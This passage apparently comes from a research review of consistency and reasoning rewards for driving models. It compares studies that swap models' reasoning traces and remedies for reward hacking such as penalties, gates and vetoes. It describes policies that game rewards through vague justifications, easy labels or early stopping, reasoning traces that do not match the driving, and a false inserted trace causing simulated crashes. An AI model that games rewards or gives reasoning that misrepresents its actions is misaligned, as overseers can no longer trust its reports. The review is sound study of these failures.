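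Pinocchio produced the most consistent policy, but its ADE was about 15 centimetres higher than with the ADE reward. It led the judge by 3.9 points on German scenes and 2.4 on about 15,000 American ones, and this lead came from the two pairs that involve the path. The judge did better on both pairs that involve the image, where Pinocchio was least accurate. Foutter and colleagues suggest that Pinocchio's weaknesses as a critic carried over into the policy. The judge also had a reference description of each scene, which probably made it easier to reward accurate descriptions.

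This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critic, because Pinocchio's reward includes an ADE term and the judge-based reward apparently doesn't. A policy trained on the judge's grade plus ADE might have closed a gap of two to four points. Foutter and colleagues also seem to have trained each policy only once, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

The swap policy's results are hard to interpret. Its reward formula never refers to the human driver's path, yet its ADE was within 3 centimetres of the ADE policy's on German scenes and slightly better on American ones. The two policies also scored similarly on every pair. The simplest explanation is that the swap reward did include an ADE term and that the swapping added little. The reward may instead have made the policy more confident, so that its sampled paths strayed less from its best guess, but such a close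 match would then be quite a coincidence.

These figures also do not show whether the swap reward worked. The reward is meant to make the path depend on the trace, but Gemini graded only whether the two agreed.

### Why predicting its own path didn't help

Only the self-prediction policy became less consistent than the SFT policy. Agreement between its labels and its path fell from 60 to 52 percent.

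Foutter and colleagues adapted this reward from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a method for language models in which a trace earns a reward if it makes the correct reference answer more likely. RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based answer checker. The driving version instead rewards a trace for making the policy's own path more likely. If the policy plans to drive into a fallen tree and writes "continue straight", the trace predicts the path very well and can earn the full reward. Under RLPR, the same trace would probably make the human driver's path around the tree less likely and earn nothing.

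That explains why the reward doesn't favour good driving, but not why consistency fell. One reason could be that text can help predict a path without describing it accurately. If a policy always swerves after writing "yield", that word makes the swerve more predictable, and the reward goes up. Gemini judges consistency by the word's ordinary meaning, so it marks the output as inconsistent.

The reward also gives very little information. The formula adds up log probabilities over 24 points, multiplies the result by ten and takes the tanh. If a trace raises the probability of each point by 1.3 percent, the sum is 0.31 and the reward is tanh(3.1), or 0.996. A trace that helps much more earns almost the same reward. The labels alone probably earn a reward near 1 in most scenes, since "turn left" makes a left turn much easier to predict, whatever the justification. If all 16 outputs for a scene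 earn about 1, GRPO has little but noise to learn from.

*RLPR* avoids part of this problem by averaging token probabilities instead of adding their logarithms. In one of its examples, the probability of the first token in a three-token answer rises from 1 to 5 percent. This raises the average by only about 0.013 but raises the sum of logarithms by 1.6, enough on its own to push the driving version's reward to its maximum.

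### Predicting the right path instead

A fairer adaptation would measure whether the trace makes the human driver's path more likely. Yunshan Wang tried this in *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a student report from Stanford. Wang is one of Foutter's co-authors and used an SFT policy and training code that the team had built.

The first obstacle was that the policy writes coordinates one digit at a time, so the probability it assigns to the digits is a poor measure of distance. If the human driver's car was at 4.00 metres, a plan of 3.99 gets every digit wrong but is only a centimetre off, while a plan of 4.99 gets the first digit right but is almost a metre off.

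Wang tried two ways to avoid this. One added a small network to turn the policy's internal state into a smooth probability distribution over paths. The other summed the probabilities of all the digit strings within 10 centimetres of the right coordinates. Both rewards compared the result with and without the trace. A third, simpler reward was the reduction in ADE from writing a trace. Two controls rewarded accuracy directly. Wang tested all of them on 2,000 scenes from each country.

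| Reward | ADE, American scenes | ADE, German scenes |
|---|---|---|
| −ADE | 6.08 m | 9.29 m |
| Reduction in ADE from writing a trace | 6.10 m | 9.23 m |
| exp(−ADE) | 6.20 m | 9.37 m |
| None (SFT) | 6.33 m | 9.43 m |
| Probability within 10 cm, with and without a trace | 6.37 m | 9.34 m |
| Smooth probability, with and without a trace | 6.40 m | 9.44 m |

The standard error on the American scenes was about 0.10 metres, so most of these differences could be noise. After 500 steps, or about a ninth of one pass over the training data, the policies had barely changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 from the starting model. In the main comparison, which trained for four passes, rewarding ADE cut the error by about a third.

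Both probability rewards also failed for technical reasons. Wang had trained the small network only on internal states of the policy that didn't include a trace. Its predicted paths were off by about 6.5 metres on those states and by 31 metres on states with a trace, so the reward mostly penalised the trace for being unfamiliar. In the other version, writing a trace shifted the probabilities of the digits away from the 10-centimetre range around the right answer.

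Wang also found that the traces hardly affected accuracy. In the 336 scenes where the policy planned all 24 points both with and without a trace, the ADEs were 6.840 and 6.841 metres. When incomplete plans were included, the ADE was 6.33 metres with a trace and 4.31 without. That gap is misleading because the policy often stopped before the 24th point when it wrote no trace, and the scoring code ignored the missing points, which are usually the hardest to predict. If no trace helps much, a reward for helpful traces has little to reinforce. However, Wang had to change the prompt to stop the policy from writing a trace, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the trace's effect.

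That scoring error could lead to reward hacking, since a policy trained on it could lower its measured error by stopping early. Foutter and colleagues' published formula averages over all 24 points, which would prevent this.

Wang concludes that the experiment did not show whether rewarding traces for predicting the right path works. This seems correct, and the self-prediction result doesn't settle the question either, because that reward left out the right path.

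In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models' reasoning for raising the log probability of a reference answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, or better. On tasks with long answers, the models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and the results only matched SFT. Rewarding the plain probability taught the models nothing on those tasks, because the chance of reproducing a long answer exactly is close to zero. A path of 24 points is more like a long answer than a short one, so these results give some reason for caution about the driving policy.

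### Gemini as teacher and examiner

In the main comparison, Gemini wrote the traces used for SFT and as the judge's references, labelled Pinocchio's training data, and graded the final results. Pinocchio is in effect a smaller copy of the grader, so a policy trained on its verdicts could learn what Gemini accepts as well as how to be consistent. The judge's reward gives a policy a weaker advantage in the final grading, because it is higher for traces that resemble Gemini's.

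The people who validated Gemini's labels saw only outputs from before reinforcement learning, half of them deliberately corrupted. Pinocchio was trained on the same kinds of output and stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. No one has checked whether Gemini's labels still match human judgments on outputs that reinforcement learning has selected for passing.

Vague wording is the most obvious way to pass. Under Gemini's instructions for the last pair, a justification passes if it "is vague and makes no specific kinematic claim". When comparing the justification with the labels, Gemini is instructed to fail it only for an explicit contradiction. Even the original traces may have contained few checkable claims, because Gemini was instructed not to name the chosen manoeuvre in the justification when writing them.

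The labels come from a fixed list, which limits vagueness, but some are much easier to satisfy than others. "Stop" requires the car to stop, whereas "set speed tracking" fits both steady driving and a gradual change of speed. A policy could therefore improve its agreement by choosing the less demanding label more often. Pinocchio's advantage over the judge is largest on the pairs where these tactics would work, but a real improvement would also appear on those pairs.

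Vagueness is unlikely to explain the whole rise in consistency. The ADE reward raised agreement between the justification and the path from 43 to 59 percent without rewarding any particular wording. The judge, which compared each trace with a reference, raised it to 65 percent. Pinocchio's further gain of six points is harder to interpret. Counting specific claims and labels before and after training would help, as would having people grade the trained policies' outputs.

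### Hazards added to the scene

Foutter and colleagues argue that consistent reasoning matters most in rare, dangerous situations. To test this, they had Gemini add a hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car driving against traffic. Gemini then compared each policy's output on the original and altered scenes. It graded whether the trace recognised the hazard, whether the path responded sensibly, and whether the trace and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard. Only the top grade counted as a success.

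These whole numbers are inferred from the percentages the paper reports. Alpamayo-1.5's percentages fit 65 scenes but not 66, so one scene was probably missing from its results.

| Policy | Trace reacts | Path reacts | Trace and path fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Trained with the judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Trained with ADE | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
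| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

The paper's headline claim is that training with Pinocchio made the policy 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo-1.5. This compares success rates of 7.6 and 4.6 percent, or five scenes and three. If the two policies were equally responsive, chance alone would split eight successes at least this unevenly almost three-quarters of the time.

Five successes is also close to what chance would produce if the policy's trace and path reacted independently. The trace reacted in 18 percent of the 66 scenes and the path in 32 percent, so both would react in about four. The comparison is rough because Gemini graded the fit separately, but it gives little sign that the trace and path were responding together.

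The path results are somewhat stronger, with 21 reactions against 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. But Alpamayo-1.5 is a different model. It also uses four cameras, and Gemini added the hazards to the front camera's frame, so Alpamayo-1.5 may have received conflicting images. The ADE policy is a better comparison because it started from the same SFT policy, and its path reacted in 16 scenes. Foutter and colleagues describe the test as a directional signal rather than a measure of driving skill, partly because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

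All of these tests were open-loop, so the policy planned a path but never drove it. They therefore did not test whether Pinocchio's training would make a moving car safer. The 15-centimetre increase in ADE that came with greater consistency might make no difference on the road, or it might grow with each new plan.

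## Intervention tests: does the stated reasoning steer the car

Consistency grades like these don't show whether a trace affects the path. Three teams tested this in 2026 with interventions on public driving models. Two found that Alpamayo 1.5's trace influences its driving, and the third found no influence.

### How to swap a trace

The method comes from work on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. But a model can also change its answer just because the text is damaged, so in later tests researchers predict what the new answer should be. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), each edit to an intermediate text, such as a checklist, implies a specific new decision.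 *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) likewise counts how often the answer changes to a target chosen in advance.

For a driving model, the test goes like this:

1. Run the model on a scene and save its trace and path.
2. Replace the trace with another, such as "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane."
3. Keep the images, the car's past motion and the random numbers the same, and let the model plan again.
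4. Compare the two paths.

The random numbers affect the path because Alpamayo's trajectory decoder starts from random noise and refines it into a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how each layer of the decoder has access to the language model's stored internal states for the images, the prompt and the reasoning trace. The trace can therefore influence the path, but the decoder may have learned to ignore it.

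Two controls make the results easier to trust. Nguyen and colleagues put each model's own trace back through the swapping procedure. Alpamayo's path didn't change at all and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres, so the procedure itself doesn't disturb the driving. Manalu and colleagues also wanted to exclude reactions to mere rewording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

```
effect of an edit = distance(path with edited trace, path with own trace)
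                  − distance(path with paraphrase, path with own trace)
```

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. But distance has no sign, so this measure doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

### ORION: agreement without influence

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested three models, including ORION, in CARLA, a driving simulator that also produced ORION's training data. Before it plans, ORION answers three questions: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. When the car was moving at 2 to 4 metres per second, ORION's stated intention to accelerate matched its driving 96 percent of the time, and its intention to slow down matched 86 percent of the time. Its traces described the road much less reliably. With a pedestrian in the lane, half to nearly three-quarters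 of the traces mentioned something that wasn't there.

The researchers then took a trace that ORION had written at a moment when it braked, and inserted it throughout a run on an empty city street. The planned distance over the next three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average. The trace's meaning can't explain this, since its instruction was to maintain speed and follow the lane. Shuffling its words into nonsense produced almost the same fall, 0.429 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appeared in every trace on that route, nearly doubled the fall, to 0.846 metres.

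Averages over nine runs on two routes were similar:

| Inserted text | Change in distance at 3 s, city | Change, suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from a moment when ORION braked | −0.43 m | −0.31 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m | −0.24 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | −1.14 m |
| "depicts", three times per answer | +0.23 m | +0.26 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, stop | +0.19 m | +0.09 m |
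| The light is red, stop | +0.22 m | +0.13 m |
| The road is clear, accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.12 m |

Text about a pedestrian or a red light made ORION plan to travel farther. When the car drove with the pedestrian text inserted, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. The braking texts used nearly identical scene descriptions, and changing the description often had a larger effect than changing the objects or the instruction. ORION had apparently learned to respond to particular words and to the length of the text.

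ORION learned by imitation, with no reward for agreement between its trace and its path, so this is not a case of a policy hacking a consistency reward. The two probably agree because both depend on the same images. The model would still score highly under a consistency rule.

### Alpamayo in the simulator

Alpamayo's agreement scores were lower. When the car was approaching a stopped car 10 to 20 metres ahead in its lane, Alpamayo 1.5's stated intention matched its driving 13 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for ORION. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Alpamayo brakes early, and the intention stated in its trace is still to brake after the car has almost stopped.

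The measure may account for part of the gap. It counts a target speed within 10 percent of the current speed as "maintain", possibly combined with a slight speeding up or slowing down. At speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, nearly all of Alpamayo's outputs fell in that range. If the target is one control step ahead, or a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 3 metres per second would have to brake fairly hard, at 3 metres per second squared, to count as clearly slowing down. ORION used a different controller, so the two models' scores may not be comparable.

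The swapped traces had the effects that their words called for. These are the average changes in planned distance at two seconds, on empty roads:

| Inserted trace | Alpamayo 1.5, city | Alpamayo 1.5, suburb | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −0.04 m |
| Stop for the stationary car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −0.07 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.05 m |

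Small changes in each plan add up once the car is driving. With the stationary-car text inserted continuously, Alpamayo 1.5 was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Without inserted text, the model failed to finish the suburban route in any of four trials. It got stuck because its traces described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers inserted the text about accelerating, it finished every time.

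Alpamayo R1 responded much more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues say the difference was three to five times, although their averages for the braking texts differ by a factor of five to eight. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which the public version of R1 did not have. Alpamayo 1.5 did, partly to make its reasoning and driving consistent. That explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways. Alpamayo 1.5 had more training data, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists a newer base model and an added ability to plan from text instructions. Learning to follow written directions could also have made the decoder more responsive to text.

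### When the trace is wrong about a real obstacle

On an empty road, little visual evidence conflicts with the trace, so Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road. They kept inserting a trace with the claim that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false trace |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
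| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false trace could override what the cameras showed only when the obstacle was less prominent. With four trials per condition, the difference between the two pedestrian positions can tell us little, but the contrast between pedestrians and the stopped car is fairly clear.

These crashes complicate the case for making a model follow its trace. When the trace controls the car, an observer can learn something from it about why the car moved, but the car can also crash because the model wrongly wrote that the road was clear. ORION is safer from this error because the meaning of its trace doesn't affect its driving.

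Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so it may have interpreted the simulator's images less well and relied more on text as a result. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits, but they expect the effects to go in the same direction on real images.

### The same kind of test on real roads

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in Korea tested both Alpamayo models on 349 recorded driving events in the models' usual input format. They tested another driving model, AutoVLA, on the same events, and ORION on 799 scenes from a different set of real images. A language model rewrote the stated decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. The researchers also negated the decision with a template or replaced it with one from another scene. For comparison, they deleted the reasoning trace or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

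The table shows how much farther the path moved, on average, than it did after a paraphrase. The last row shows how far blanking the cameras moved the path, for scale.

| Change | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace deleted | 0.18 m | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Meaningless filler | 0.19 m | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Decision rewritten | −0.02 m | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
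| Decision negated | 0.11 m | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Decision from another scene | 0.02 m | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Cameras blanked | 2.41 m | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, and each response was 14 to 19 percent as large as its response to losing its cameras. Its trace therefore has a moderate influence with real images too. ORION again responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decisions, about three-quarters as much as Alpamayo 1.5 did.

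Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, probably because the trace usually repeats what the decoder can already get from the images. Deleting the trace therefore removes little information, but replacing it with a contradictory instruction gives the decoder something new to respond to. A deletion test alone would have missed the trace's influence on the path.

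The evidence on steering is weaker. R1's path, like Alpamayo 1.5's, ended on the side named in its trace only about half the time (59 of 121 scenes for R1). But Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the path's endpoint, which a bend in the road can shift to the wrong side. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from the other set of real images. Yet on both sets, deleting its trace or replacing it with filler moved its path more than changing the stated decision did, so the decision again had weak influence on the path despite high agreement.

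The KAIST team also erased the object that a trace had named as the reason for its decision. The new traces no longer mentioned the erased objects, which suggests that the traces depended on the images. But the new paths didn't always match the new decisions. In one example, the reasoning changed but the path stayed about the same.

### Five contradictory reasons and no response

*CausalDriveBench*, by researchers at Fastcode AI, Renesas and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, reports the opposite result. It includes a test on a single real scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 five replacement reasoning traces: a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a light that had turned red, an instruction to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. The planned paths stayed close together.

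The researchers repeated the probe with the camera images hidden, with the car's past motion hidden, and with both hidden. Alpamayo's paths still didn't separate, even when the replacement trace was almost the only information left about the scene. OpenREAD, another driving model, also ignored the traces while it had images. Its paths began to differ when the images were hidden and spread further when the past motion was hidden too, as one would expect if the model uses its trace as a fallback. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that Alpamayo's reasoning is decorative with respect to its driving.

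The main part of the benchmark asks 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The researchers compared driving models with the general models they were built on:

| Driving model | Score | Score of the general model | Difference in points | Reinforcement learning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 66.0% | −2.3 | Answers to open questions, and the path |
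| ReCogDrive | 54.3% | 62.9% | −8.7 | Simulated driving only |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 70.6% | −33.7 | Reasoning, its consistency with the path, and the path |

*CausalDriveBench* suggests that the consistency reward caused Alpamayo's large loss. On this account, the reward favours explanations that fit ordinary driving paths, so training would discourage correct reasoning about an unusual or imaginary situation if it matched no path the model normally plans. OpenREAD's reward for good answers doesn't depend on the path it plans. ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning changed only the planner, not the language model, so its loss must come from earlier training.

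The researchers present this as a hypothesis. They had only three models trained by reinforcement learning and did not retrain any of them with a different reward. OpenREAD also had a more direct advantage, since its training rewarded answers to questions and the benchmark consists of questions. UniDrive-VLA, which the paper does not list among those three, still scored 11.2 points below its general model, so training on driving data can evidently cause a sizeable loss without a consistency reward.

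Alpamayo's score may also partly reflect the test format. It scored 36.9 percent, while random guessing would score 45.8. On yes-or-no questions about whether an irrelevant object was affecting the car, it was right only 17 percent of the time. A model that had lost its knowledge would tend towards 50 percent, so it seems likely that Alpamayo is biased towards one answer or has trouble following the format, which would lower its score because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong.

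An analysis of the models' internal states does support some unusual change in Alpamayo. It estimates how many independent directions each layer uses to distinguish its inputs:

```
effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i · log p_i )
```

Here p_i is the share of variation along direction i. The rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 40 if it is spread evenly over 40. For three of the four question levels, the average rank in Alpamayo's last ten layers was between 1.4 and 3.7, compared with 43 to 58 in its general model. OpenREAD showed no such collapse. This is evidence that Alpamayo's training as a whole changed how it processes questions, but it can't isolate the effect of one reward.

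### Why the findings on Alpamayo 1.5 might differ

The disagreement matters because Alpamayo 1.5 is the most relevant model for judging consistency rewards. If its trace does not affect the driving, the reward may have made the trace match the car's actions without making it influence them. The simulator results suggest instead that reinforcement learning helped give the trace control of the car.

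| | Nguyen and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Simulator | Real | Real |
| Amount of testing | Seven runs of 38 steps, plus a second route | One scene | 349 events, three runs each |
| Source of the path | Alpamayo's own decoder | Not specified for the probe | Alpamayo's own decoder |
| Control for the swap | Own trace reinserted | None reported | Own trace reinserted, and a paraphrase |
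| Effect of changed meaning | Clear, in the right direction | None visible | Clear, direction not measured |

Simulator images alone can't explain the conflict. Weak vision should make the text more influential, but in the probe the text had no influence even with vision removed. The KAIST results also show an effect on real images.

A more serious possibility is that the probe didn't test the part of the model that normally plans the path. According to NVIDIA's model description page, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), a separate diffusion decoder produces 64 points over 6.4 seconds. In its main trajectory tests, *CausalDriveBench* instead has Alpamayo write up to six points as text. The language model generates those coordinates, so they may behave differently from the decoder's path. The prompts for these tests don't ask for reasoning before the coordinates, so the probe presumably used a different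 set-up, but the paper doesn't specify the probe's prompt or decoder.

The main tests also used an unfamiliar input format. NVIDIA says it tested Alpamayo 1.5 only with frames a tenth of a second apart, whereas *CausalDriveBench* supplied frames half a second apart. If the model processed these frames as if they were a tenth of a second apart, other vehicles would have seemed to move five times as fast. This could have worsened both its answers to questions and its planning.

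The probe also doesn't check that the replacement text reached Alpamayo's decoder. OpenREAD's response suggests that the swap worked in that model, but Alpamayo may pass text to its planner differently. Elsewhere in the same paper, text clearly affected Alpamayo's written coordinates. When a prompt described an imagined change to the scene, only 34 percent of Alpamayo's paths stayed essentially the same, compared with 99 percent of ORION's. Although this test changed the prompt rather than the reasoning trace, the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such premises enter through a channel that has no effect.

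The results may conflict partly because some effects were harder to see than others. The probe's conclusion is based on plotted paths, without reported distances. A car at 8 metres per second covers 16 metres in two seconds, so the roughly 0.4-metre effect in the simulator would shorten its path by 2 or 3 percent. On a straight road, the shorter path would overlap the longer one except at its end. A left or right turn should be easier to see, but there is only weak evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's trace controls steering.

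The two larger studies make it likely that the trace affects how Alpamayo 1.5 drives, because both measured the effect with suitable controls and one used real images in the model's own format. The single-scene probe is a reason to check how far that effect extends, particularly to steering.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would give Alpamayo 1.5 the same five contradictory traces on several hundred real scenes, including the one from *CausalDriveBench*. The scenes would need frames a tenth of a second apart. Otherwise, as before, an unchanged path could mean either that the input was unfamiliar or that the text has no effect. For each scene, researchers would generate one path with the model's own decoder and another as written coordinates, keeping the random numbers fixed wherever possible. If only the decoder's path changed with the trace, the choice of output would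 explain the conflict.

The comparison should include the original trace, a paraphrase, shuffled words and filler, since ORION showed how easily meaningless text can move a path. It should also record the direction of each change. Text about braking should shorten the path, and text about moving left should shift it left relative to the lane. Repeating the test with the images partly obscured would show whether the text's influence grows as vision gets weaker, as the simulator results suggest.

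This would show how Alpamayo 1.5 uses its trace, but not why. To find out why, a developer would have to train copies of one model with and without the consistency reward, keeping the data and other rewards the same, and run the trace swaps and the causal questions on each copy. The same comparison could be run on newer systems. One is Alpamayo 2 Super, the 32-billion-parameter successor described in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. None of the three teams tested that model.

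## Design choices that reduce exploitation

Developers can make a reward for reasoning or consistency harder to exploit, and several recent experiments compare ways of doing so. Most of these designs have trouble with decisions that are wrong but consistent, where a driving model's reasoning trace gives the wrong action and the car carries it out.

### Scoring something the policy does not write

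A policy can raise its consistency score by changing either its plan or its action to match the other. The basic defence is to add a score that depends on something outside the output, such as the human driver's path or a hidden answer key. A policy that always outputs "keep lane, maintain speed" then loses reward in every scene that calls for braking.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several remedies for reward hacking in a testbed where researchers can measure both the true reward and the proxy. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to hack during supervised fine-tuning. With a flat penalty for every detected hack, the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on two programming tests outside the training task, from 38 to 15 percent on one and from 14 to 3 percent on the other. With inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during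 training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit, the true reward fell early on and only partly recovered.

The researchers also removed every hacking example before SFT and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits behaviors it already has. The filter also requires the outside check only once, whereas a penalty requires it throughout training.

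All these remedies require some access to ground truth, which developers using an LLM judge often lack. In driving, the recorded path is an imperfect reference. An outside score also does not show whether the policy acts on its reasoning trace. A wrong but consistent decision can still earn the highest total reward if the other scores outweigh the outside one.

### Sums, products and vetoes

Suppose a developer gives each output a trace grade, a consistency score and a trajectory score, all between 0 and 1. The veto in the last column sets the total to zero if the trajectory score is below 0.3.

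| Output | Trace | Consistency | Trajectory | Sum | Product | Sum with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written trace, bad path | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average trace, average path | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Vague trace, good path | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

When the scores are added, the output with the well-written trace scores highest despite its bad path. The consistency score doesn't prevent this, because the trace matches the path. The veto and the product both put the average output ahead, but the product also gives zero to the output with the best driving, because the consistency rule couldn't match that output's vague trace to its path.

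*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules on language models, using the same starting model, data and training budget for each rule. One reward was for a correct answer. The other was for something much easier, either a response under 200 tokens or a negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader. The table shows the share of held-out mathematics problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

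| Reward | 1.7B model, short | 1.7B model, negative | 4B model, short | 4B model, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Sum, weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

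With the equal sum and the reward for short responses, both policies ended up writing a bare guess of about nine tokens. A small weight on the easy reward prevented collapse in only one of four cases. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why. If none of the eight answers in a group is correct and one is short, the short answer earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. After the division, its advantage is about 2.47, the same as it would be with a weight of 0.9, so the small weight has no effect on hard problems. But omitting the division didn't prevent collapse with the equal sum, which still rewards an easy success as much as a hard one.

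Taking the minimum of the correctness and length rewards failed for a different reason, although the minimum worked well for combining step scores within a solution. When rewards are 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, so both give zero reward to a correct answer that is too long. The larger model's short guesses were right about one time in five, so guessing earned more reward on average than solving the problem at length.

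Li and colleagues' gate allows only correctness to cancel the reward:

```
reward = correct · (1 + λ · short) / (1 + λ)
```

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. The gated policies' solve rates were 3 to 5 percentage points lower than those of policies trained on correctness alone, but their responses were 33 to 44 percent shorter. The gate also worked in programming, where an easy way to earn reward was to write programs that ran quickly or exited at once.

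These results conflict with *MO-GRPO* (2025), which rescales each reward because GRPO favours whichever one varies most. Rescaling consistently avoided reward hacking in the paper's tests on translation and instruction following, but policies trained this way collapsed in all four mathematics settings in Li and colleagues' comparison. Although rescaling gives the rewards equal influence, it doesn't stop a policy from pursuing the one that is easier to earn.

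The developer also has to decide which score should act as the gate. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and chose the reward that moved the policy least from its starting point. This method picked correctness every time, but correctness was measured with an answer key or unit tests, and the competing rewards were deliberately easy. The method might not work as well for choosing between two LLM judges, and a reward that barely moves the policy could still be a bad one.

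A veto on the trajectory blocks a wrong but consistent decision only if the trajectory score penalises the mistake. The original NAVSIM score ignored driving direction, so a veto based on it could allow a car to say it would move into oncoming traffic and then do so.

### When few outputs pass the veto

If no output in a group passes the veto, every reward is zero and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. With eight outputs per group and a 30 percent chance that each one passes, this happens in about 6 percent of groups. With a 5 percent chance it happens in 66 percent of groups, and with a 1 percent chance in 92 percent. Sampling 64 outputs per group would lower that 92 percent to 53 percent, but it would require eight times as many samples.

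The veto can also make the trace grade irrelevant. If only one of eight outputs passes, its advantage under ordinary GRPO is about 2.47, whether its total reward is 1.3 or 2.8. On hard scenes, a careful explanation may therefore be reinforced no more strongly than a careless one.

Verma describes an agent that learned to raise its rewards for particular behaviours while its answers got worse. Gating those rewards on correctness stopped this. Enough outputs passed the gate because the correctness measure gave partial credit. For tasks where nearly every output would score zero, Verma recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, adding partial credit or training on easier problems first.

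A softer gate can keep more of the learning signal. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by a factor that depends on length. With a continuous task reward, this shortened responses without lowering the reward, while fixed thresholds gave lower rewards and overly short responses. But a soft gate can fail in groups where every output is bad. If all eight paths score 0.1, multiplying the path score by the trace score still ranks the outputs by their traces. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies the small differences, so the policy could learn to write better explanations without driving any better.

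*VeriGate* (2026) uses step scores only for groups of attempts where the answer checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from. When researchers used step scores as the whole reward, the scores rose quickly but correctness barely improved. Under *VeriGate*, both rose together. The risk is that step scores provide the training signal on problems where every attempt fails, and Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems.

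### Checking the judge's criticisms

A judge can give the right score for the wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on the format of its response and on how close its score was to an expert's. It could therefore invent faults in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward, as long as its score matched the expert's.

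To close this loophole, experts rated some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model to do the same. This meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was a product:

```
verifier's reward = format · closeness to expert score · quality of criticisms
```

The average quality rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so some of the gain could come from learning to write criticisms that it rates highly rather than better criticisms.

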